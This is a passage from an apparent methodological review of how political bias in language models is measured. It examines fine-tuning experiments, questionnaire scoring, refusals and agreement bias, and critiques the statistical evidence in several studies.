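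Mazeika and colleagues estimated language models' utilities for 150 American policy proposals. They also estimated utilities for more than 30 politicians and party averages by having Llama 3.3 70B simulate each one, then summarised all the utilities with principal components. The language models formed a tight cluster, which they interpret as a left-leaning bias. The politicians' positions come from Llama's simulations, so the distances are less reliable than those based on recorded votes.

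Mazeika and colleagues then tried to shift one model's utilities toward the preferences of a citizens' assembly, reasoning that a representative group would have balanced preferences. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the assembly. For each question, it simulated six citizens with profiles from US census data, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 of these questions to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the assembly's votes. An extra term in the training objective discouraged changes to the model's internal activations on ordinary text.

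On 2,550 questions not used in training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training clearly worked, but the test questions were fairly similar to the training questions. All 12,746 questions compared pairs drawn from the same 373 outcomes, so the average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. If Mazeika and colleagues split the data by question, as their description suggests, the model could do well on new pairs by learning roughly how much the assembly valued each outcome. A test on outcomes that never appeared in training would have been harder.

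The assembly is also a doubtful standard of political balance. Half of its simulated citizens were Democrats and half were Republicans, with no independents. Democrats were instructed not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which probably moved the target to the right. Six votes also give only a rough estimate. If the population the assembly represents were evenly divided, the standard error of an outcome's vote share would be 0.20.

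Mazeika and colleagues report that training visibly reduced political bias on their map, but they do not give a number for the change. The 90.6% figure measures agreement with the training target, so it is not an estimate of how far the model moved on a political scale.

### From large shifts to small ones

In these experiments, political scores respond when someone deliberately changes a model's answers, especially when the change is large and covers many subjects. But detecting a large shift does little to establish the smallest shift a scale can detect. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 well-placed items and the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.42. A true shift of 3 units is about seven standard errors and almost impossible to miss, but a true shift of 0.3 units would reach significance only about 11% of the time. A researcher who reports only the large shift has therefore not shown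 that the questionnaire can detect an accidental change.

Calibrating on extreme models can make this problem worse. If every left-wing version disagrees with an item and every right-wing version agrees with it, the item gets a high discrimination, but its cutting point could be almost anywhere between the two groups. An ordinary model may be too far from that point for the item to detect a small shift. To measure accidental changes, the questionnaire needs items whose answers vary among ordinary models.

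Unplanned shifts may also follow a different pattern from deliberate ones. Training a model toward conservatism usually covers many subjects, so the model's answers move together and a single θ summarises them well. An accidental change may affect only one subject, or only the model's tendency to agree, so a scale that measures coordinated political change well could still mismeasure it.

A large score change alone doesn't show that a model was deliberately trained toward a political position. Kamal and colleagues found a 4.28-point economic shift in Mistral after training it on scientific summaries. That shift is larger than the 1.03-point economic gap that Paschalides and colleagues produced between progressive-left and left-wing models, and more than half of their 7.38-point gap between progressive-left and centre. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions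 of Mistral and different prompts.

Experiments that deliberately train a model toward a political position measure a scale's sensitivity, meaning how often it detects a real shift. They do not measure how often the scale indicates a shift when the model's political positions have not changed. Estimating that false-alarm rate would require a comparison copy trained on non-political material, and none of the three studies trained one.

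A more informative experiment would vary the amount of political training. A researcher could train copies of a model on data in which 0%, 5%, 20% or 100% of the examples have a political slant, with several random seeds at each level and separate left-wing and right-wing versions. The researcher would estimate the item parameters from other models and use neutral test prompts. The copies trained without slanted examples would show how much scores move without political training, and the others would show how much slanted data it takes for the left-wing and right-wing versions' scores to differ reliably.

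## Experiments with training not meant to change political views

Most fine-tuning has no political purpose, such as training models to summarise documents, sort reviews or answer customers. If a model's political score moves after such training, either the training changed the positions the model expresses or the test gave a false alarm. Kamal and colleagues found the 4.28-point shift in Mistral after training on scientific summaries as part of a broader experiment on this question.

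### Eight datasets and four models

Kamal and colleagues chose four common tasks and paired a neutral dataset with a political one for each.

| Task | Neutral dataset | Political dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, centre or right |
| Conversation | General conversations | American voters discussing politics with language models |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political questions and answers |
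| Summarisation | Scientific papers | News stories about politics |

Researchers fine-tuned four small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 3 7B and Mistral 7B) on each of eight datasets separately, which gave nine versions of each model, including the original. They gave every version the Political Compass Test in ten phrasings and under eight combinations of sampling settings, which produced 2,693 complete tests.

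They first used analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the scatter within the groups would produce. Its F statistic is close to 1 when the grouping makes no difference. The interaction measures how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on the phrasing. Asterisks mark values that are not significant at the 5% level.

| F statistic | Gemma | Llama | Falcon | Mistral |
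|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social axis: phrasing | 29.1 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Social axis: fine-tuning | 32.8 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 13.3 |
| Social axis: interaction | 2.2 | 1.0* | 0.5* | 3.4 |
| Economic axis: phrasing | 21.5 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Economic axis: fine-tuning | 44.1 | 44.0 | 0.02* | 221 |
| Economic axis: interaction | 4.6 | 1.9* | 1.1* | 2.9 |

Fine-tuning had a significant effect in seven of the eight cases. The paper also reports an interaction as a general result, but only Gemma and Mistral show one.

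Falcon's economic value is 0.02 even though the economic scores of individual fine-tuned copies changed. The analysis treats all eight copies as one group, so shifts in opposite directions cancel. The eight differences range from −1.12 points after mathematics problems to +0.58 after political questions, and average about −0.1.

Kamal and colleagues then compared each fine-tuned copy with its original. The next table gives the number of tasks, out of four, on which they report a significant shift.

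| | Social, neutral data | Social, political data | Economic, neutral data | Economic, political data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Falcon | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total (of 16) | 15 | 13 | 11 | 11 |

Neutral data significantly moved the score in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political data did so in 24. These counts are slightly uncertain. The paper sets the significance level at 0.01, but the counts match a level of 0.05, and four of the 15 neutral shifts on the social axis have p-values between the two. The detailed results also show only two significant social shifts for Falcon when trained on political datasets, not three. On a second questionnaire, the four-axis 8 Values, political data moved scores somewhat more often than neutral data, in 52 of 64 comparisons against 45.

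The shifts were also about the same size for Gemma, Llama and Falcon, whose economic scores moved by an average of 0.85 points after neutral training and 0.89 after political training. Mistral moved further after scientific summaries (4.28) and general conversations (3.93) than after their political counterparts (2.36 and 2.19).

Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data makes no difference, but their results support a narrower claim, that knowing whether a dataset is political does not help to predict which dataset will have the larger effect. The datasets may well have different effects, since the neutral and political copies often had very different scores when compared directly. For example, the copies of Llama trained on mathematics and on political questions were 2.8 points apart on the economic axis, and the mathematics copy was further from the original.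 The political datasets also had no common slant, so there was no reason to expect them to push a model in a particular direction.

### What a significant shift leaves open

A significant shift can be small. For example, training Gemma on film reviews moved its social score by 0.35 points on a 20-point scale, and this counts as one of the 26 neutral shifts.

The direction of the shift can also depend on the precision of the model's weights. Kamal and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, once at full precision and once with the weights compressed to four bits each, as in their main experiment. Training on film reviews moved the full-precision model's social score by 4.11 points and the compressed model's by 3.78 points in the opposite direction. Both results are highly significant. The paper describes the overall trends as consistent across the two versions, which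 is true of their significance but not their direction.

Most of the datasets had only one training run per model, so a p-value for Llama's mathematics copy describes only that copy.

The tests also treat near-duplicate results as independent. Each copy contributes up to 80 results, but the eight sampling settings mostly had little effect on the scores. If all eight gave identical scores, the F statistics would be about eight times too large. Dividing them by eight would leave Mistral's economic value at about 28, far above the threshold of roughly 4. On the social axis, the values for Llama, Falcon and Mistral would fall below the threshold and Gemma's would be just above it. The real correction is probably smaller, because one of the settings did affect Falcon and Llama.

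### From base model to assistant

Turning a base model into an assistant can also move its political scores. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the questions from the Cooperative Election Study to the base and instruct versions of three models. Each version answered each question five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first. The researchers used the most frequent answer to each question to place each version on the scale they had built for voters, where in 2022 strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

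| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftward move, 2022 questions | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Leftward move, 2024 questions | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Conservative answers, base (2022) | 46% | 37% | 26% |
| Conservative answers, instruct (2022) | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Variance of answers, base (2022) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Variance of answers, instruct (2022) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

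Qwen's move of 3.4 points is almost half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Aldahoul and colleagues infer that the later training, rather than the pretraining text, produces most of the partisan pattern. This fits Qwen and Falcon better than Llama. Llama's base version already scored −1.73 on the 2022 scale and its instruct version scored around −2.75, so more than half of its distance from zero was present before the later training.

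They also report that the instruct models became more consistent, because the variance of their answers fell. As in the comparison with voters, this variance depends only on the share of conservative answers, so the gain mostly restates the leftward move. If each answer x is +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal, then x² is always 1, and

variance = average of x² − (average of x)² = 1 − (average of x)².

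The base version of Qwen gave 21 conservative and 24 liberal answers, which makes the average −0.07 and the variance 1.00. The instruct version gave 9 conservative and 37 liberal answers, so the average is −0.61 and the variance 0.63. (Falcon's published figures agree with the formula only if its percentages are out of all 46 questions, including the few it did not answer.)

The voter scale gives some questions more weight than others, so a model's average answer does not fully determine its position. But the two move together closely enough that the fall in variance adds little to the evidence. A separate test of consistency would check whether the model's few remaining conservative answers are on the questions where liberals most often give conservative answers, or whether its answers stay the same when the questions are reworded.

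It is also uncertain whether the base models held moderate positions. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other three base models mostly gave the same answer in both orders, so they were not simply choosing the first option. But a model that answered "support" to every proposal would also give the same answer in both orders, and it would score near the centre if some proposals were liberal and others conservative.

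### Which stage of training sets the stances

Bhatia and colleagues trained base models and tested them at regular intervals to see when the change happened, which a comparison of finished base and instruct models does not show. They used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and asked 550 open questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o judged the stance of each answer and agreed with the researchers' own reading in 92% of a sample of 100.

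The supervised fine-tuning experiments used two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that another language model wrote. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its probability of answering neutrally on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. After training on Alpaca, the same model's probability of a neutral answer changed by only 0.01, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

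These changes match the stances in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Nobody assembled either dataset to teach political positions, so this is good evidence that ordinary training material can contain stances that a model then adopts. This may also explain Mistral's large shift after training on general conversations, although Kamal and colleagues did not measure the stances in that dataset.

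Preference optimisation usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues applied three algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, to two standard sets of preferred and rejected responses, and most of the reported changes were small. But with one of the datasets, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate change, which is more than the effect of Alpaca on immigration.

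The researchers suspected that standard preference data has little effect because the preferred and rejected responses usually differ in style, not stance. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive response as preferred, the effect depended on the algorithm. DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

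A model that becomes supportive on every topic may just have become more agreeable, and one that becomes neutral may have learned to avoid taking sides, so these results can't be read directly as movement to the left or right. They are also consistent with the leftward moves of the released instruct models, because a model can give a balanced answer in free text and still choose the liberal option when it has to answer in one word.

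### Favourite sports teams

Terry used training data that contained no political statements but had a possible political association. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were trained to answer "What's your favorite sports team?", one on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative.

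The test had nine preregistered questions on subjects including gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, immigration, climate change and the two main parties. The models rated each from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely responses.

The prediction failed. Both copies differed clearly from the original on many questions, but they mostly resembled each other. Both supported the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and abortion, a liberal one, more than the original did. Both often rated their support for the immigration agency ICE at 0, while the original rated it at 5.

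The two copies were trained in opposite directions, so they should have moved apart if the regional associations had caused the shift. Since they moved together, the cause is probably something the two datasets share, such as the short, opinionated answers.

Loss of coherence may also explain the shift. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned copies spread theirs more widely, which alone can move an average. If a model always rates gay marriage at 9, and training makes it pick a number at random 10% of the time, its average falls to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 8.55, which looks like a slight loss of support. A rating at the end of the scale can move only inwards, so random errors there will always look like moderation.

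Terry also asked the copies to explain some of their ratings, 50 times for each. The original almost always gave a relevant reason, but the fine-tuned copies often did not. The southern copy once rated gay marriage at 1 and then called marriage equality "a basic human right". The coastal copy explained a rating of 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

Training a third copy on equally short answers to factual questions, such as the capitals of countries, would have helped to separate these explanations. If its ratings had scattered in the same way, the likely cause would be the format or intensity of the training. If only the sports copies had changed, the habit of stating a preference would be a more likely cause.

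### Slanted economics and a balanced control

Graham and colleagues wrote right-wing, left-wing and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions and trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. They repeated this with the answers rewritten in a chatty assistant's tone, and with 62 practical business questions. The slanted answers expressed views on economics, so this training was not neutral, but it did not cover other subjects.

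GPT-4.1 itself scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table gives the change from the original model, averaged over ten subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice, health and cultural taste.

| Training answers | Right-wing | Balanced | Left-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic prose | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Assistant's tone | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Practical business advice | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

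The balanced copy trained on academic prose moved significantly to the right on all ten subjects. A study without this copy would have attributed the right-wing copy's entire shift of −0.20 to right-wing content. Relative to the balanced copy, the right-wing copy shifted by about −0.15 and the left-wing copy by about +0.24.

Graham and colleagues' confidence intervals account for variation from the choice of test questions, but not for variation between training runs. The three kinds of training data partly make up for this. All six slanted copies moved in the expected direction on average, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the directions were random.

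The shift also appeared in answers that did not need a language model to score them. On 159 two-option questions, the right-wing copy chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, the balanced copy 60% and the left-wing copy 84%. Graham and colleagues also measured how closely each copy's answers to OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, resembled those of Democrats and Republicans. Compared with the original, the right-wing copy was closer to Republicans but no further from Democrats. The partisan change is clearer with the balanced copy as the control, because the right-wing copy was then both further from Democrats (by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1) and closer to Republicans (by 0.013).

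Open questions gave more striking results. The researchers asked "What do you think about immigrants?" and seven similar questions, 20 times each. A judge model rated 28% of the right-wing copy's answers as extreme, but none of the original model's or the balanced copy's. Another copy, trained on 100 answers expressing a taste for country music and a conservative outlook, gave extreme answers 51% of the time.

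Material that someone might use at work had similar effects. Training on fifty answers to questions about hiring, pay and conflict at work moved GPT-4.1 by +0.15, almost as far as the left-wing economics answers did. The answers read as professional advice, but they consistently attributed individual complaints to systemic causes, a slant that an employer might overlook.

Some of what the copies learned looks more like word association than politics. When asked about physical directions, the right-wing copies were more likely to turn right or choose starboard, and the left-wing copies were more likely to turn left. This suggests that a questionnaire with "left" and "right" in its answer options could exaggerate a shift in values.

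When Graham and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary assistant examples to the training data, the left-wing shift fell by about half, to +0.10, and the right-wing shift almost disappeared, at −0.02. They also put five training examples in the prompt without training the model. The left-wing examples moved the model by +0.15, compared with +0.21 for the trained copy in the same comparison. The right-wing examples had almost no effect outside economics, whereas training on them did have an effect there.

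The replication on Gemma 3 12B, an open model, is weaker than the paper suggests. The changes below are on the same 0-to-1 scale, on which the original Gemma scored 0.582.

| Training data for Gemma | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing economics | −0.039 | −0.056 to −0.021 |
| Balanced economics | −0.060 | −0.068 to −0.053 |
| Accurate food-safety advice | −0.032 | −0.039 to −0.024 |
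| Left-wing economics | +0.087 | +0.071 to +0.103 |

Training on balanced answers moved Gemma further right than training on right-wing answers did, and training on advice about bacteria and refrigerators moved it nearly as far. All three copies were still slightly left of the midpoint, 0.5. One explanation is that dry, factual training made Gemma's answers drier and less opinionated, which brought a slightly left-leaning model closer to the middle. The two-option questions did separate the copies, with the right-wing copy choosing the left-leaning option 21% of the time, the balanced copy 32% and the original 39%.

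### False alarm or side effect

The weak point in Kamal and colleagues' case against the test is the comparison of fine-tuned models with people who read neutral text. Unlike reading, fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every answer. The WildChat and Alpaca results also show that general-purpose data can change the stances a model expresses in free text. A test that detects such a change is working correctly, even if nobody expected the change.

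Still, the reversal in Llama 3.2 1B and the dependence of Mistral's shift on phrasing make some of these scores look unreliable. Whether the shifts are real may depend on the model and dataset, and it matters to anyone who monitors models. A company that investigated every statistically significant shift would have to investigate all 16 neutral copies in Kamal and colleagues' data, because each shifted significantly on at least one axis. If the shifts are not real, 26 of the 32 comparisons were false alarms, a rate of about 80% for a test with a nominal rate of 5%.

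Different controls address different sources of false alarms.

| Possible cause of the shift | Control |
|---|---|
| Chance differences between training runs | Several copies for each dataset, with different seeds |
| Format or tone of the training answers | A copy trained on balanced or factual answers in the same style |
| Loss of coherence | Spread of repeated answers, and tests of general ability |
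| More willingness to answer or agree | Separate counts of refusals, and items with reversed wording |
| A habit limited to questionnaires | Open questions on the same subjects |

The evidence from Graham and colleagues is the strongest because it includes several of these checks. Their economics copies scored within one percentage point of the original model on a school mathematics test, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Terry's results show signs of incoherence, so they are poor evidence of new political positions. Kamal and colleagues' experiment has neutral copies but no political scores from repeated runs and no open questions, so its results could reflect either general damage or new political positions.

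The neutral copies can still serve as a baseline. Of the 12 neutral copies of Gemma, Llama and Falcon, three moved by more than one point on the economic axis, one of them by 3.2. A one-point shift after political training would therefore be unremarkable, whatever its p-value.

A modest experiment could settle the Mistral result. A researcher could train ten copies on the scientific summaries and ten on equally long summaries of something else, such as film plots, each with its own seed, and give all of them both the questionnaire and open questions about taxes, trade and regulation. If the science copies moved in the same direction on both measures and the film copies did not, something in the scientific summaries would have changed the economic positions Mistral expresses. If both groups moved together, the cause would be summarisation training in general, and the open answers would show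 whether it had changed those positions or only how Mistral fills in a questionnaire.

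## Forced answers, refusals and the habit of agreeing

A model may answer a questionnaire one way and write something quite different when it has no list of options. Most political tests of language models are forced-choice, meaning the model must pick a listed answer and cannot decline or reply in its own words. Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies up to February 2024 that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four options every time. Some of the researchers argued that forcing an answer brings out a model's underlying bias. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes sides only when forced to, the side it picks is poor evidence of its values.

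### Answers with and without pressure

Ten models received the 62 items with the four options listed but no instruction to choose one. Mistral 7B gave a usable answer to about three quarters of the items, Llama 2 13B to 45% and Llama 2 7B to 6.5%. In 95 of 100 unusable replies examined, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 of the 100 were plain refusals. Another 63 argued for both sides and 22 for one side, so some replies contained a position that the four options did not record.

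Next, the researchers added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 then answered at least 80% of the items. The two GPT-4 versions gave almost no usable answers under any instruction, and the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Which models get a political score therefore depends partly on how researchers pressure them to answer.

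In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B had to write about each statement, for example in a blog post, and GPT-4 judged whether the text agreed with it. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when it picked an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues describe the written answers as more right-leaning and more libertarian. The evidence for the rightward economic shift is weak. Their percentages correspond to 4 of 6 economic items moving right for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral, which are too few items to distinguish the result from an even split. Every change was from agreement to disagreement, so the models may simply agree more readily when they pick an option than when they write.

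The written task also kept some of the pressure, because the prompts told the models to take a clear stance, and both models are now old. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Letting a model write an answer in English before it picked an option moved its scores an average of 0.65 points left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction. The comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model, and neither average differs clearly from zero. When the Qwen models also reasoned at length before answering, the differences from direct choice grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. These results support the finding that the format matters, but the shift on the economic axis is in the opposite direction from the earlier results.

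Debevc and colleagues used the strictest kind of forcing for direct choice. They read the model's probabilities for the four answer labels and rescaled them to add up to 1. Suppose a model has a 99% probability of starting its reply with a disclaimer, 0.6% of choosing "agree" and 0.4% of choosing "disagree". After rescaling, the probability of "agree" is 60%. The method removes random variation from sampling, but a researcher who looks only at the rescaled numbers would not know that this model almost always declines.

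### How the Political Compass adds up answers

Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the unpublished scoring formula of the Political Compass. They submitted 372 random sets of answers, recorded the two scores for each, and fitted a linear formula to 322 of them. The formula predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
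| Items that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average effect of going from one extreme answer to the other | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Items on which agreement moves the score one way or the other | 9 and 9 | 31 and 12 |
| Standard deviation of the score under random answering | 1.98 points | 1.24 points |

Each item counts towards at most one axis, and the item about restricting monopolies counts towards neither. The economic score depends on few answers with large weights, so it is the noisier of the two. A model that answered at random would score more than two points from the economic centre about a third of the time.

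Kamal and colleagues found a 4.28-point economic shift in Mistral. No economic item is worth more than 1.38 points, so at least four of the 18 items must have gone from one extreme to the other, or more items must have changed by smaller steps.

On the social axis, a habit of agreeing can look like a political position. Agreeing moves the score one way on 31 items and the other way on 12, a difference of 19. A model that always picks the same extreme option should therefore score about 19 × 0.47/2, or 4.5 points, from the centre. Debevc and colleagues calculate 4.36 points and state that always choosing "strongly disagree" gives an authoritarian score. That direction is probably wrong, because a prompt that raised agreement with several statements made the social score more authoritarian in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. The prompt told models to accept each statement's premise.

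If agreement is usually the authoritarian answer, the libertarian shift in the written answers needs no political explanation. The percentages that Röttger and colleagues report correspond to 20 of 26 social items (77%) moving in the libertarian direction. Switching from agreement to disagreement on randomly chosen social items would move about 72% of them in that direction, because agreement is the authoritarian answer on 31 of the 43 social items.

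Forced answers still depend on content, at least in larger models. Debevc and colleagues varied the order of the options and their labels, so a model that ignored the statements would choose the left-wing side half of the time on the economic items. Gemma 3 1B chose it half of the time, so its score near the centre is not evidence of moderate views. Gemma 3 27B chose it 71% of the time.

The 27B model's score could also move without much change in how often it gave left-wing answers. When told to answer as a centrist, it chose a "strongly" option on 21% of the economic items instead of 61%, but the share of left-wing answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

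### Refusals as missing answers

Survey researchers can ignore skipped questions if people skip them at random, but models refuse some subjects far more than others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a comparison of models with respondents to the European Social Survey, excluded every question that at least one model refused completely. That rule removed the question on left–right self-placement, which a study of ideology would most want to keep. Human respondents also skipped this question more than any other, but only 14.9% of them did.

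Refusal also depends on how a company has trained and set up its model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared six systems in 7,500 conversations with simulated users of different political views, and counted a reply that took no position as a refusal. On abortion, GPT took a position with every user, Gemma with none, and Claude with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else. All six would side with the user about pineapple on pizza, so they could express opinions on harmless subjects. Barmettler had to leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of a study of Swiss referenda because it refused 98% of the proposals in the main condition.

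Fine-tuning can change refusal rates drastically. In the experiment by Wachter and colleagues, GPT-3.5's rate fell from 92.55% to below 2%. Such a drop can shift a model's political score even if its stances stay the same. Suppose a model would give 12 left-wing and 8 right-wing answers if it answered all 20 items on a questionnaire. Before tuning, it refuses 8 items, 6 of which would have received right-wing answers. After tuning, it answers every item, with its stances unchanged. The table shows the average score, counting each left-wing answer as −1 and each right-wing answer as +1.

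| Treatment of refusals | Before | After | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | −0.67 | −0.20 | 0.47 to the right |
| Score them as 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 to the right |
| Use only the 12 items answered both times | −0.67 | −0.67 | None |

An item response model that skips refusals does no better. With a = 1.5 and b = 0 for every item, its estimate of θ moves from −1.07 to −0.27, a false shift of 0.8 units.

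Scoring refusals at the midpoint can create an apparent shift even when refusals fall evenly on both sides. If the same model refused half of its left-wing and half of its right-wing answers, its score would appear to move left, from −0.10 before tuning to −0.20 after it. Barmettler scored unusable questionnaire answers at the midpoint but also tried other values, and the models remained clearly separated from the average Swiss parliamentarian with every value.

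Scoring only the items answered both times removes the false shift, but it leaves 8 of the 20 items unexamined. It is more cautious to calculate the range of scores that the refused items allow. The score before tuning would be −0.80 if the model had given left-wing answers to all 8, and 0 if it had given right-wing answers. The score after tuning, −0.20, lies inside this range, so the data do not show that the model shifted.

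Refusals should also be counted separately. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that an evaluation which filters them out before scoring cannot detect a model that refuses one group more often than another. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), one small model often refused a survey question in its original wording but answered a paraphrase, so using only the paraphrase would have hidden the refusals. Some apparent refusals are objections to the answer format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that in 118 of the 121 replies flagged as refusals, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the moral question but would not put it on a numerical scale.

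All these corrections assume that the model has an answer it withholds. That is plausible for a voter who skips a question, but a model that argues both sides whenever asked may have no hidden answer, and neutrality is then the position it expresses. In that case, tuning the model to take sides changes its expressed positions, but no score on a left–right scale can represent where it started.

### A habit of agreeing

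Agreement bias creates a different problem, because the model does answer. To include it in the two-parameter model, add a constant c to the log-odds of agreeing:

log-odds of agreeing = a(θ − b) + c.

Suppose every item states a right-wing view, with a = 1.5 and b = 0, and a language model has θ = −0.5. Fine-tuning raises c from 0 to 0.75 and leaves θ unchanged. A standard item response model has no c, so the extra agreement appears as a shift in θ of 0.75/1.5, or 0.5 units to the right.

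To correct for the habit of agreeing, the researcher matches each right-wing statement with a reversed, left-wing item that has the same cutting point and a discrimination of −1.5. The habit then pushes the model's estimated position to the right on the original items and to the left on the reversed ones.

| | Agrees with right-wing items | Agrees with left-wing items | Estimated θ, right-wing items only | Estimated θ, both kinds |
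|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 32% | 68% | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After tuning | 50% | 82% | 0.00 | −0.44 |

Nearly all of the false shift disappears. The remaining 0.06 arises because the standard model still has no term for agreement, and it disappears if the researcher also estimates c. If the questionnaire were only partly balanced, with a 31 to 12 split like the social axis of the Political Compass, about half of the false shift would remain, or 0.26 units in this example.

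Balancing a test with reversed items can also mislead, because it can make a model that always gives the same answer look perfectly average, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out in their 2026 argument against giving human tests to AI. A strong habit of agreeing pulls a balanced score towards the centre, and tuning that weakened the habit would let the score move outwards. Researchers should therefore report agreement with left-wing and right-wing items separately, as well as the combined score.

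Models can also be biased toward answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts and varied the wording. A neutral question asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. Braun concludes that models answering in English tend to say "no", regardless of whether that answer accepts or rejects the label.

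The published counts instead suggest that either the models tended to reject whatever claim the question contained, or the neutral wording favoured the label listed first. Under the neutral wording, GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times out of 3,394. It accepted the same claims 1,249 times when it had to answer yes or no, and 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed. When asked "do you disagree?", it accepted them 1,476 times by answering "no". That is fewer than the neutral answers imply, so a bias towards the word "no" does not by itself explain the results. All five models show the same pattern on this question.

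Legal classification differs greatly from politics, but the result is a reason not to assume that models always lean towards agreement. A model that rarely refuses can still have a response habit. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the largest biases appeared in models that refused less than 1% of the time.

### Separating traits from response bias

The most extensive measurement of these habits comes from personality and risk questionnaires. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. About half of the items for each trait were reversed, so an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool".

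Let F be a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items, R the average answer to the reversed ones, and m the midpoint of the answer scale. Then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

response bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with F = 4 and R = 3 has a trait score of 3.5 and a bias of 0.5. If training raised both averages by half a point, the trait score would stay at 3.5 and the bias would rise to 1. On a questionnaire with only the ordinary items, this would look like an increase in the trait.

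Among people, F and R had a strong negative correlation, between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait, as expected if people respond to the content. Among models, the correlation was positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that agreed more with the ordinary items usually agreed more with their opposites too. Meyer and colleagues calculate the share of variation due to response bias as (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 81–90% among models and 9–16% among people. Some models leaned towards agreement, others leaned towards disagreement, and five gave the same number for every item.

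A habit of agreeing can also make a model's answers look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, the models' answers looked more consistent when there were fewer reversed items, with a correlation of −0.95. Where nearly all items pointed the same way, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good. On balanced questionnaires, consistency fell to about zero. Sakhawat and colleagues found that differences between models account for about 90% of the variation on most political axes, but these differences may not be political, because a stable habit of agreeing would also produce them.

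The 81–90% figure is a share of the differences between models, so it would be high even if every model had a definite personality, provided that they all had roughly the same one. Chatbots that share a left-wing lean could produce a similar result on a political questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues did not test politics, and they tested only finished models. The models' biases were fairly stable within a questionnaire, which helps before-and-after studies, because a bias that training leaves unchanged largely cancels out when the two scores are compared. Whether fine-tuning usually leaves these biases unchanged is an open question.

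### Do the items work the same way in models?

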